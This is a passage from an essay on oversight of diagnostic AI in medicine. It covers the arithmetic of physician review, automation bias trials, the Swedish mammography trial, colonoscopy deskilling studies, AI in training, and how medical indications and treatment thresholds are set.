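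Some edits also addressed problems that the diagnostic scores may not have reflected. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore ranked an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. According to Vedadi and colleagues, the supervising physicians could consistently correct invented or misremembered details, and their edits improved the follow-up plans. However, the raters judged that the physicians had not edited the message to the patient appropriately in 43% of scenarios.

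All the authors work for Google, and they expect trained supervisors to do better than these did. They also warn against treating the comparison as a measure of ordinary clinicians, because the workflow suited the AI and was new to the clinicians. The experiment shows that an experienced physician with the full transcript, an editable draft and no patient waiting may add little to the diagnosis. Serious harm is too rare for 60 scenarios to show how often such a physician would prevent it.

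### The arithmetic of review

Why a competent reviewer can make good drafts worse is easiest to see with numbers. Let *a* be the probability that the machine is right. Let *d* be the probability that the reviewer corrects the machine when it is wrong, and *f* the probability that the reviewer overrides it when it is right. The probability that the final answer is right is then

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*

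The first term covers the correct answers that the reviewer leaves unchanged, and the second covers the errors that the reviewer corrects. Suppose the reviewer corrects 30% of errors (*d* = 0.30) and wrongly overrides 5% of correct answers (*f* = 0.05). If the machine is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 60 of its 200 errors and overrides 40 of its correct answers, for a net gain of 20 correct answers. If the machine is right in 900 cases, the same reviewer corrects 30 errors and overrides 45 correct answers, for a net loss of 15.

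| Machine alone | After review | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75.5% | +5.5 |
| 80% | 82.0% | +2.0 |
| 90% | 88.5% | −1.5 |
| 98% | 93.7% | −4.3 |

Review raises accuracy only while *a* is below *d*/(*d* + *f*), which is about 86% for this reviewer. Above that point, review lowers accuracy even if the reviewer is as careful as before, because a more accurate machine leaves fewer errors to correct and more correct answers that the reviewer could wrongly change.

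The formula assumes that every case has one right answer and that all errors are equally harmful. At 90% accuracy, the reviewer introduces 45 errors for every 30 repaired, but review is still worthwhile if a repaired error would have done more than one and a half times as much harm as an introduced one. A physician who orders some needless blood tests but catches a missed heart attack easily meets that condition.

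The formula also assumes that *d* and *f* stay the same as the machine improves, but they may change. A reviewer who learns that a system is very reliable may override it less often, which lowers *f*, but may also check it less carefully, which lowers *d*. The errors that remain in a better system may also be harder to spot.

Reviewing only doubtful cases can work better than reviewing everything. Suppose a machine classifies 80 of 100 cases as clear and 20 as doubtful. It is right in 95% of the clear cases and 70% of the doubtful ones, so its overall accuracy is 90%. If a reviewer checks all 100 cases, accuracy falls to 88.5%, but if the same reviewer checks only the doubtful ones, it rises to 91.1%. The gain depends on the machine correctly identifying which cases are doubtful.

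PulmoFoundation's researchers also ran an experiment from which *d* and *f* can be estimated for real clinicians. Eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases twice, with and without the software's prediction, at least four weeks apart. They were right in 83.2% of readings on their own and 91.7% with the software. But the displayed prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings, which implies that the software alone would have scored 97.7%. The pathologists reached the right diagnosis in 26 of those 120 readings, so *d* was about 0.22. Their 91.7% score implies that they were wrong in about 7% of the readings in which the software was right, so *f* was about 0.07. With these values, review would help only a system that was right less than about 76% of the time.

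*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* does not draw this conclusion, and stresses that all eight pathologists improved with the software. The software did help them greatly, but on these questions they also made its answers less accurate. The questions were narrow, such as whether a tumour began in the lung or spread there from elsewhere, and had a fixed set of answers, so the result does not show that the software could run a pathology service.

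### How often wrong advice misleads clinicians

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking even when it is wrong, explained only a small part of the low *d* in the lung experiment. The pathologists gave the same wrong answer as the software in 93 readings, but in 81 of them they had also been wrong without it. The software tended to fail on cases that the pathologists found difficult too. A second reader helps most when the two readers make different mistakes, but the pathologists and the software often made the same ones.

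Other experiments have produced much larger effects by planting errors in the AI's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI and checking its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the physicians received sound recommendations in all six cases, and the other half received deliberately wrong ones in three. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians given only sound advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given some wrong advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points.

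If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the whole loss came from the other three cases and was about 28 points in each. In those cases, the second group received bad advice and also missed out on good advice. The trial cannot separate these two effects because it had no group without AI. Physicians who diagnosed the cases without help might also have scored below 84.9%.

An older experiment with mammograms, described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, has the same limitation. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Even very experienced radiologists did worse when the suggestion was wrong, rating 46% of mammograms correctly, compared with 82% when it was right. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were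 20% and 80%. A real system that was wrong this often would probably lose its users' trust, so these figures are better evidence that automation bias exists than of how common it is in clinics.

Researchers can isolate the effect by recording what clinicians think before they see the advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) did this with pathologists who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample. In 560 assessments with AI, the pathologists switched to the AI's side of an important threshold 67 times. The switch corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one 38 times (about 7% of all assessments). The effect was much smaller than in the results with planted errors, but here too the advice did more harm than good.

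Clinicians also make the opposite mistake, as the Kenyan clinical officers did when they disregarded sound advice from AI Consult. In the formula, automation bias lowers *d* and unjustified distrust raises *f*. A warning to "be sceptical of AI" may therefore reduce automation bias but increase unjustified distrust.

### Clinicians, machines and the two together

Across many studies, AI tends to improve clinicians' performance more reliably than clinicians improve AI's. Liu and colleagues combined 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, their main finding was that AI generally helped clinicians, but the combination beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Rajiva Gupta, a physician, writes in the Hindustan Times article *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* that clinicians in these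 studies did seven percentage points better with AI than without it, but fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone.

The average therefore supports giving AI to clinicians who work without it, but gives much less support for having a clinician check every decision of an AI that already outperforms the clinician. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found a similar result for language models. In studies that also tested the AI alone, adding a clinician did not always improve on the AI's performance.

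*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) summarises a *JAMA* essay in which the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors take the argument further. They rely partly on a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, in medicine and elsewhere. It found that combining people and AI improved results where people were the better of the two, but made them worse than AI's alone where AI was better. Emanuel and his co-authors blame the worse results on experts' tendency to override algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate, and on the gradual loss of skill among people who rely on them. They expect AI to be ready to work alone in some, perhaps many, clinical tasks by 2030.

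Two of the essay's co-authors have a financial interest in its conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI health company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. The essay also acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulations, and that a few recent studies still found physicians equal to AI or better. The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians still hold that AI should support physicians' judgement, not replace it.

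A more technical objection is that the experiments may have been unfair to the human reviewers. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 74 studies behind the finding that human–AI combinations do not outperform the better of the two alone, and traces the result to experimental designs that paid too little attention to human learning. Clinicians can learn where a system tends to fail only by finding out when it was wrong, and a single session with six written cases offers little chance of that. The objection is plausible, but many clinics would not provide this feedback either, and a physician who approves renewals all day without hearing what happened to the patients will not learn much.

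### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that clinicians and AI can work well together comes from breast cancer screening. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned almost 106,000 Swedish women to one of two screening procedures and followed them for two years. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI sorted the mammograms into those that needed one radiologist and those that needed two, and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

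Screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly received a negative result, so detecting more cancers did not increase the rate of false alarms. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* gives the trial's earlier results as 29% more cancers detected and 44% less reading work for radiologists.

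The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are found after a negative screening and before the next one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of showing that AI was not appreciably worse.

The trial compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it. It had no group in which the AI decided alone, so its results do not measure what the radiologists added to the AI, and they do not contradict the arithmetic of review. The trial shows that a health service can have one radiologist instead of two read many of its mammograms without missing more cancers, as long as the AI helps choose which ones get a second reader. The radiologists examined the images themselves instead of merely approving a report written by the software, so they were better placed to check the AI than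 a clinician who sees only a summary.

### What makes review work

Many suggest that clinicians record their own diagnosis before they see the machine's. This keeps the two opinions independent and reveals any disagreement, which is a reason to look again. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested the idea in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 American physicians and a specially instructed version of GPT-4. Some physicians gave their own diagnosis first, and others saw the AI's analysis first. The system then compared the two opinions and criticised both.

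Physicians scored 82% when they assessed the case before seeing the AI's analysis and 85% when they saw the analysis first, against 75% with conventional resources such as reference works. The small difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but physicians who saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by about nine points. Strong influence from the AI helps on average when the AI is usually right. An independent first reading should be more valuable when the AI is weaker, or when its mistakes are dangerous and the clinician can recognise them.

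The physicians' answers also influenced the AI's output. When physicians gave their three diagnoses first, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A clinic that wants two separate opinions therefore has to withhold the clinician's answer from the software as well as the software's answer from the clinician.

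Independent readings take time, and saving time is one of the main reasons to use the software. If supervising g-AMIE takes 60% of the time a consultation does, a physician who could see 20 patients in a day could supervise about 33. A physician who first worked through each transcript without the draft would lose much of that advantage. Some tools may save no time even without this step. Wang and colleagues found no overall difference in time in three studies that measured it.

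A heavy caseload also makes it difficult to stay alert for rare errors. If the software is right 98% of the time, the physician who supervises 33 cases a day will meet an error about every day and a half, among some 50 cases that need no change. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that keeping a human in charge works only if people review AI output effectively and consistently, which they do not always do. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the experts did not accept wrong advice more often under time pressure, but when they did accept it, their estimates were further off.

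Software can help clinicians by pointing to the cases that deserve attention. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with the help of ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted errors in its recommendations for three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each recommendation, a traffic light based on the combined ratings of three different language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The method's weakness is that an error shared by all three models would get a green light.

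Hiding doubtful output altogether is riskier. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that clinicians showed less automation bias when the AI withheld its uncertain predictions, but missed more cases of disease. They may have taken the absence of a warning as reassurance.

A reviewer can add most by having information the machine lacks. The woman on an anticoagulant never mentioned her ibuprofen, so it is not in the transcript, but a physician who telephones her may learn of it in a minute. The physicians who supervised g-AMIE complained that they could not easily contact the patient or arrange more urgent care. The clinicians in Boston, who met their patients, wrote more practical plans than AMIE.

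Access to the patient raises *d* for the errors that a better model cannot remove, because the facts were never in its input. Calling the patient also takes time, so a clinic would have to reserve it for decisions where a missing fact could do serious harm, such as renewing a drug that causes bleeding.

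## What happens to diagnostic skill when machines do the diagnosing

Only a physician who knows that painkillers matter will ask the woman on an anticoagulant about ibuprofen. Checking a machine's decision takes much of the same knowledge as making it, and physicians build and keep that knowledge mainly through practice, some of which they lose when software makes the diagnoses. Automated diagnosis could therefore slowly weaken the supervision that is supposed to make it safe. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a guide for people who perform ultrasound scans, argues that trainees who learn anatomy and measurement only with AI may never be able to recognise when the AI is wrong. The guide acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of this in ultrasound.

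With software that is right 80% of the time, the reviewer in the earlier example raised accuracy by two percentage points. If years of approving drafts weakened that reviewer's skill, so that they corrected 15% of the software's errors instead of 30%, and nothing else changed, review would lower accuracy by one point.

### Losing a skill, never acquiring it, and learning the machine's errors

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* adopts Berzin and Topol's distinction between losing a skill and "never-skilling", the failure to acquire one. They add "mis-skilling", in which a clinician learns to repeat the machine's errors. A cardiologist who stops reading heart tracings may become slow and unsure but can probably recover with practice. A resident who has always read the computer's interpretation first may never have learned to read the tracings. A physician who has learned from faulty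 software to call a harmless irregularity atrial fibrillation may keep doing so after the hospital replaces the software.

Mis-skilling has some experimental support. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked university students to imagine they were clinicians and classify tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. The students classified 60 samples with advice from an AI that made a systematic error, then 25 alone. In the researchers' earlier work with this task, people had repeated the AI's error after its advice stopped, although the rule was simple and they could apply it well without help.

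Warnings reduced the problem. Students who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time picked up less of its bias than students who read that it was right 80% of the time. But in another of the experiments, people with AI advice made more errors, even after a warning, than people who had worked alone throughout. The disease was invented and the participants had no clinical knowledge to fall back on. Experienced physicians may therefore resist the bias better, although real diagnoses seldom come with a rule as clear as counting cells.

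### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that experienced physicians lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a physician uses a flexible camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the physician finds at least one adenoma. Patients of physicians with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

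Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres then used it on some days and not on others, following a random schedule. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

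Before the software was introduced, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, with the software off, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). This is a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the association remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. Advanced adenomas matter most for cancer, and the number found per examination did not change.

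The main difficulty is that much else changed in those months. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that tired or hurried physicians might have missed more. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, pointed out that the study lacks withdrawal times, the time physicians spend inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera back. Without them, nobody can tell whether the physicians were rushing.

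The detection rate also fell most where it had been highest, which suggests regression to the mean. It fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the fourteen men.

On days with the software on, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may overstate the benefit of AI, because the physicians in the comparison groups had already lost some skill. But the lower rate with AI counts against a simple loss of unaided skill, which should mainly affect the days without AI. Busier clinics or different patients would lower detection on both kinds of day.

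Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades, and Osmani thought the physicians might only have changed their habits. An eye-tracking experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite found that physicians' eyes moved less when the software was on. A physician who has come to expect the software's marks may search less actively when they are missing. That habit would harm patients as much as a loss of skill would, but it should be easier to reverse.

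### A Norwegian trial finds no loss

The closest thing to a replication appeared in June 2026. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a rougher measure than the adenoma detection rate because it relies on the endoscopist's estimate of size.

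| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so a fall as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. The inexperienced group's result is harder to interpret because three of its seven members did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and all seven had gained up to two years' experience by then, which could have hidden a loss.

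Both results may be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the software is gone, which fits a lapse of attention better than a loss of ability. This would not reassure a clinic that uses AI every day and has an occasional failure, because its physicians, like the Polish endoscopists, would still be using AI on other days.

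*Augmentation or erosion?* treats the Polish result as a signal that needs testing. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also calls it contested, and cites a large body of contrary evidence from earlier technologies. That reading is fair, since the study gives good reason to measure physicians' unaided performance but little basis for predicting how much of it they will lose.

### Trainees, and whether AI can teach

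Some worry about never-skilling, in which trainees who rely on AI never learn to diagnose on their own. The usual reply is that AI can teach, and several small studies support this. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes one in which 12 residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who learned with AI scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* (2026) reports that junior radiologists who trained with AI detected 86–90% of cleft lips and palates on fetal scans, compared with 77–83% after traditional training.

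How trainees perform once the AI is off matters most for supervision. *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* describes a trial in which surgical trainees practised stitching kidney tissue with a robot while software displayed an expert's movements. These trainees continued to outperform the control group in three sessions without guidance. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with detection software did better in their later independent colonoscopies, but the study covered only six people.

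These results concern detecting things in images and handling instruments. Diagnosing from a patient's story may be different, and the evidence there is less favourable. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, gave 111 novice medical students correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. The misleading explanations made the students less accurate, and the correct ones did not significantly improve their accuracy. Students who read misleading explanations were also about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

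Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) report a more hopeful result in *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking*. Among 372 medical students on a year of clinical rotations, those who used diagnostic AI more later scored higher for critical thinking, though this may be because keener students used it more. Senior physicians guided the students' use of the software, so the result is weak evidence of how it would affect a resident using it alone on a night shift. A teaching program can require an answer from the learner before it explains any mistake, but software built to save time usually gives the answer straight away.

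### When the diseases themselves change

A physician can keep every skill and still be unable to judge a machine's output. In *Ontological deskilling*, Germenis (2026) uses the title term for cases where medicine redraws its disease categories and competence learned on the old ones no longer fits. "Ontological" refers to what kinds of things exist, in this case what counts as a disease.

The cause is precision medicine, which groups patients by molecular and statistical features to choose treatments. It has split breast cancer into subtypes that respond to different drugs, and some cancer drugs now target a mutation wherever the tumour began. After treatment for leukaemia, a patient may have no visible disease while a sensitive test still detects traces of malignant cells. Germenis describes this state, called minimal residual disease, as neither illness nor its absence. AI also groups patients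 in ways that predict an outcome without explaining it.

Suppose software assigns the woman with atrial fibrillation to "cluster 4", whose members have more strokes than her age and other illnesses would suggest. Her physician understands atrial fibrillation but does not know what the members of cluster 4 have in common, what would move her out of it, or what finding would show that she does not belong there. The physician therefore has little basis for accepting or rejecting the software's advice.

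One objection is that medicine has always revised its categories and physicians have always had to catch up. Germenis replies that the revisions are now constant and that several kinds of category coexist, each suited to a different purpose. The objection still seems right about breast cancer subtypes, which oncologists have learned like any other new fact. It is weaker for groups like cluster 4, which may have no explanation to learn. "Deskilling" is also an odd word when nobody has lost a skill. Germenis offers the idea to help people notice a problem and does not measure how common the problem is.

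The distinction matters for training. Germenis notes that a programme against ordinary deskilling tests whether physicians can still do the task without assistance. That test cannot show whether they understand a category that exists only because a computer or a molecular test produces it. Germenis recommends "critical nosological awareness", which means using disease categories competently while knowing what each was made for and that it may change.

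### Whether anyone would miss the skill

Physicians once diagnosed diabetes by tasting urine, and losing that skill has not harmed patients. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) similarly compare diagnostic AI to calculators and autopilots. They argue that when a tool reliably does one part of a job, people practise that part less and turn their attention to others. They consider this harmless as long as institutions preserve the abilities people need when the tool is unavailable or wrong.

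Patients may benefit from AI overall even if physicians perform worse when it is unavailable. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If that gain is real, and physicians' detection rate is six points lower than before whenever the software is off, patients as a group still benefit as long as it works more than about 43% of the time, so an occasional cyberattack would not cancel the benefit. However, the Polish figures show no gain on AI days to offset the loss. A colonoscopy can usually wait until the system is back, but a suspected stroke cannot, so emergency departments have more reason than screening clinics to maintain unaided skill.

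Wrong output is the harder case, and the comparison with older tools does not hold for it. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that a laboratory analyser supplies a number for the physician to interpret, while diagnostic AI supplies the interpretation. A physician who can no longer measure blood sugar by hand can still notice that a result does not fit the patient, but one who can no longer interpret findings may not.

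*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that the gains from AI in colonoscopy are smaller or less consistent for serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can become cancer. In a letter printed alongside one by van de Sande and colleagues, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that endoscopists will look for the software's marks instead of polyps. They would then miss what the software does not mark.

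Others expect physicians to develop a new skill in place of the old one. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* describes a shift from memorising facts to validating and overseeing the output of algorithms. Part of this skill is new, such as knowing which kinds of patients are rare in a system's data, but it seems to supplement clinical knowledge more than replace it. The Taiwanese oncologists were able to correct Watson's doses because they knew oncology, and the physicians in Pakistan did worse with faulty advice despite 20 hours of training in AI. The new skill is also of no use when the system is down.

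### Remedies, and which of them anyone has tried

Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods of work or simulation without AI, and to record each team's results with and without it. The Polish centres already had something close to scheduled work without AI, since their endoscopists did 648 of 1,382 examinations without it in the second period. If AI caused the fall in detection, doing nearly half the examinations unaided did not prevent it. Practice with feedback on what the physician missed might do better. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

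Periodic testing would at least reveal a loss of diagnostic skill. A useful test would include cases in which the software is wrong, because a physician who diagnoses well alone can still accept a bad suggestion. Warnings about error are easy to give, and they partly worked in Vicente and Matute's experiments, which tested only students.

A stricter proposal is to let clinicians use a system only after they have shown they can manage without it. *Flight rules for clinical AI*, which draws on aviation, suggests restricting trainees' access until they have basic clinical competence, and monitoring their skills afterwards. According to Developments Today, a 2026 article in *Nature Medicine* sets out three phases: students first show that they can reason without AI, then learn how far to trust its output, and only then use it with patients under supervision. An educator quoted in the AMA's *Resident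 physicians are using health AI tools. Now what?* asks whether residents should likewise show that they can write a clinical note before software writes it for them.

The proposal is sensible, but withholding the software from trainees could mean that about 8 more patients in every 100 leave with an undetected polyp, unless a senior colleague is watching. In the Norwegian trial, inexperienced endoscopists found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before they had AI and 39.5% with it. A hospital could prevent many of these misses by having trainees search first without the software, then switching it on for a second look.

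There are still few formal requirements for the competence of physicians who oversee diagnostic AI. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum for using AI safely, but Vicente and Matute note that current laws require human oversight without defining what competence the overseers need. Utah's acne trial judges the software by how often it agrees with the reviewing physicians. If those physicians lose skill or begin to defer to the app, agreement will rise even though the app has not improved.

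## Medical indication: from a diagnosis to a justified treatment

Utah judges its acne app by how often physicians agree with it, but a physician who agrees that a patient has acne may still think the drug is wrong for her. The medical indication is the judgement that a treatment is justified, and a diagnosis alone does not settle it. That judgement depends on what the treatment is for, how likely it is to work in this patient, and how much harm is acceptable in return.

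### What an indication consists of

Dutzmann and colleagues base the medical indication on empirical, final and causal grounds. The empirical ground is medical knowledge that a measure is a responsible response to a condition that the physician has diagnosed as precisely as possible. The final ground ("final" in the sense of purpose) is a worthwhile goal that the measure can achieve. The causal ground is a reasoned expectation that the measure will improve this patient's situation.

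All of these grounds support an anticoagulant for the 72-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation. Such drugs prevent strokes in people with her condition, she wants to avoid a disabling stroke, and nothing about her kidneys or other medicines makes the drug unlikely to help her. If she were dying of cancer and had two weeks to live, she would still have the same diagnosis, but the drug would no longer be indicated because it could not achieve the goal of preventing a stroke next year.

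The Bundesärztekammer stresses that choosing a goal is partly a moral judgement. Medicine's recognised goals, such as preventing disease and relieving pain, change over time, and no measurement can establish them. A diagnosis describes the patient's condition, whereas an indication also implies that something ought to be done about it.

To reach an indication, the physician examines the evidence to judge whether the measure can achieve the goal in this case and whether anything rules it out. The physician also estimates the prognosis, which is the likely course of the illness given its severity and duration and the patient's age and other diseases. Finally, the physician weighs the possible benefit against the possible harm in light of the patient's own values and wishes.

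An indication is often a matter of degree. If a measure is very unlikely to achieve the goal, Dutzmann and colleagues call the indication borderline or questionable, and expect the physician to discuss it thoroughly with the patient. If the likely harm exceeds the benefit, the physician may not offer the measure at all. In a real hospital, each of the extra blood tests MIRA ordered would also have needed an indication.

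Because experience and personal attitudes influence the judgement, Dutzmann and colleagues suggest asking whether independent colleagues in the same specialty would have decided the same way. The Bundesärztekammer likewise expects physicians to decide by rules, so that their decisions are transparent, predictable and even-handed. This is in tension with its view that an indication is not an algorithm, but the Bundesärztekammer also expects physicians to adapt the rules to each patient and treats the resulting indication as open to revision at any time.

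English-speaking ethicists discuss medical indication in several other terms. They ask whether a treatment is appropriate or medically necessary, and call it futile if it cannot achieve its goal. "Futility" applies only to hopeless treatments, and "medical necessity" usually comes up in questions of payment, whereas even a routine prescription needs an indication. In a 2000 World Health Organization report cited by Dutzmann and colleagues, appropriateness depends on effectiveness, cost-effectiveness, and agreement with ethical principles and people's preferences. Dutzmann and colleagues themselves exclude cost-effectiveness from the indication, and hold that a treatment remains indicated even when it is unavailable.

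### Why patients may refuse but not demand

A patient who refuses treatment asks the physician only to leave her body alone, whereas demanding treatment means asking another person to act, usually with money and staff time that other patients also need. German law therefore treats refusal as a right of defence, which needs no medical justification. Dutzmann and colleagues add that physicians also have rights and that nobody can force them to carry out a measure that is not indicated. Carrying out such a measure may even be criminal bodily harm.

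Suppose a man with an ordinary cold wants an antibiotic. If his physician is right that the drug would do nothing for him, refusing to prescribe it deprives him of no medical benefit and spares him the side effects. This argument for refusing is much weaker if the physician is wrong. Patients can refuse a treatment that a physician wrongly considers indicated, but their right to refuse is no safeguard when a physician wrongly rules a treatment out, because the physician never offers it.

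Medical indication matters most at the end of life. According to Dutzmann and colleagues, when life-prolonging treatment is no longer indicated, the physician must change the goal to palliative care, which relieves symptoms without trying to cure. This change does not legally require consent from the patient or a representative. Dutzmann and colleagues do expect the physician to explain regularly and openly whether the indication still exists, which gives the family a chance to object but not to veto the decision. A physician or automated system that judges treatment "not indicated" therefore has a great deal of power.

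### The treatment threshold

A diagnosis is often only probable, but the physician must still decide whether to treat. In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer described how to make this decision when no further test is available. The physician treats if the probability of disease is above the treatment threshold, which is the probability at which treating and not treating are equally good.

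Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the disease. Let *B* be the net benefit of treating someone who has it, which is how much better that person does with treatment than without. Let *C* be the net harm of treating someone who does not have it. Treatment then brings an expected benefit of *pB* and an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*C*. It is worthwhile if

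*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

*How do physicians decide to treat* gives the example of a sore throat that may or may not come from streptococci, bacteria that an antibiotic can kill. Suppose, for illustration, that the antibiotic does 10 units of good if the patient has the infection and 1 unit of harm if not. The threshold, meaning the probability of infection above which the expected good outweighs the expected harm, is then 1/11, or about 9%. For a patient who once had a bad reaction to an antibiotic and weighs the harm three times as heavily, the threshold is 3/13, or about 23%.

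Suppose software correctly estimates a 15% probability of infection for both patients. If 100 people like the first patient are treated, the 15 with the infection gain 150 units in total and the other 85 lose 85, so treatment is worthwhile. For 100 people like the second, the gain is again 150 but the loss is 255, so the same estimate supports treating the first patient but not the second.

| How the patient weighs harm | *B* | *C* | Threshold | Decision at 15% |
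|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 10 | 1 | 9% | Treat |
| Three times as heavily, if only people without the infection suffer it | 10 | 3 | 23% | Do not treat |
| Three times as heavily, if people with the infection suffer it too | 8 | 3 | 27% | Do not treat |

The last row is more realistic, because an antibiotic can cause side effects whether or not the patient has the infection. The benefit of 10 was 11 minus 1 unit of harm. With 3 units of harm, the benefit falls to 8.

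Thresholds also differ greatly between diseases. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out that physicians may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly, but want to be almost certain of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy. For the same disease, the threshold is lower in a severely ill patient, who has more to lose from waiting.

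The model leaves out a lot. At 15%, most physicians would take a throat swab before deciding. Djulbegovic and colleagues also note that physicians seldom use the model, and that its thresholds often look implausible compared with what physicians do in practice. It is more useful for showing what a decision depends on than for making it.

The woman with atrial fibrillation needs a different calculation because her diagnosis is certain and the uncertainty is about whether she will have a stroke. For such cases, Djulbegovic and colleagues derive a threshold for the risk of the event that treatment is meant to prevent. This threshold equals the harm of treatment, multiplied by the weight the patient gives that harm relative to the event, and divided by the proportion of events that treatment prevents.

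Suppose a drug prevents two-thirds of strokes and causes serious bleeding in 1% of patients a year. If a patient considers a bleed as bad as a stroke, the drug is worthwhile once her yearly stroke risk exceeds 1.5%. If she once nearly died of a bleed and considers it three times as bad, the threshold rises to 4.5%. A software estimate that her risk is 3% is important information for her physician, but the indication still depends on how she feels about bleeding.

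### Can a machine assess the evidence?

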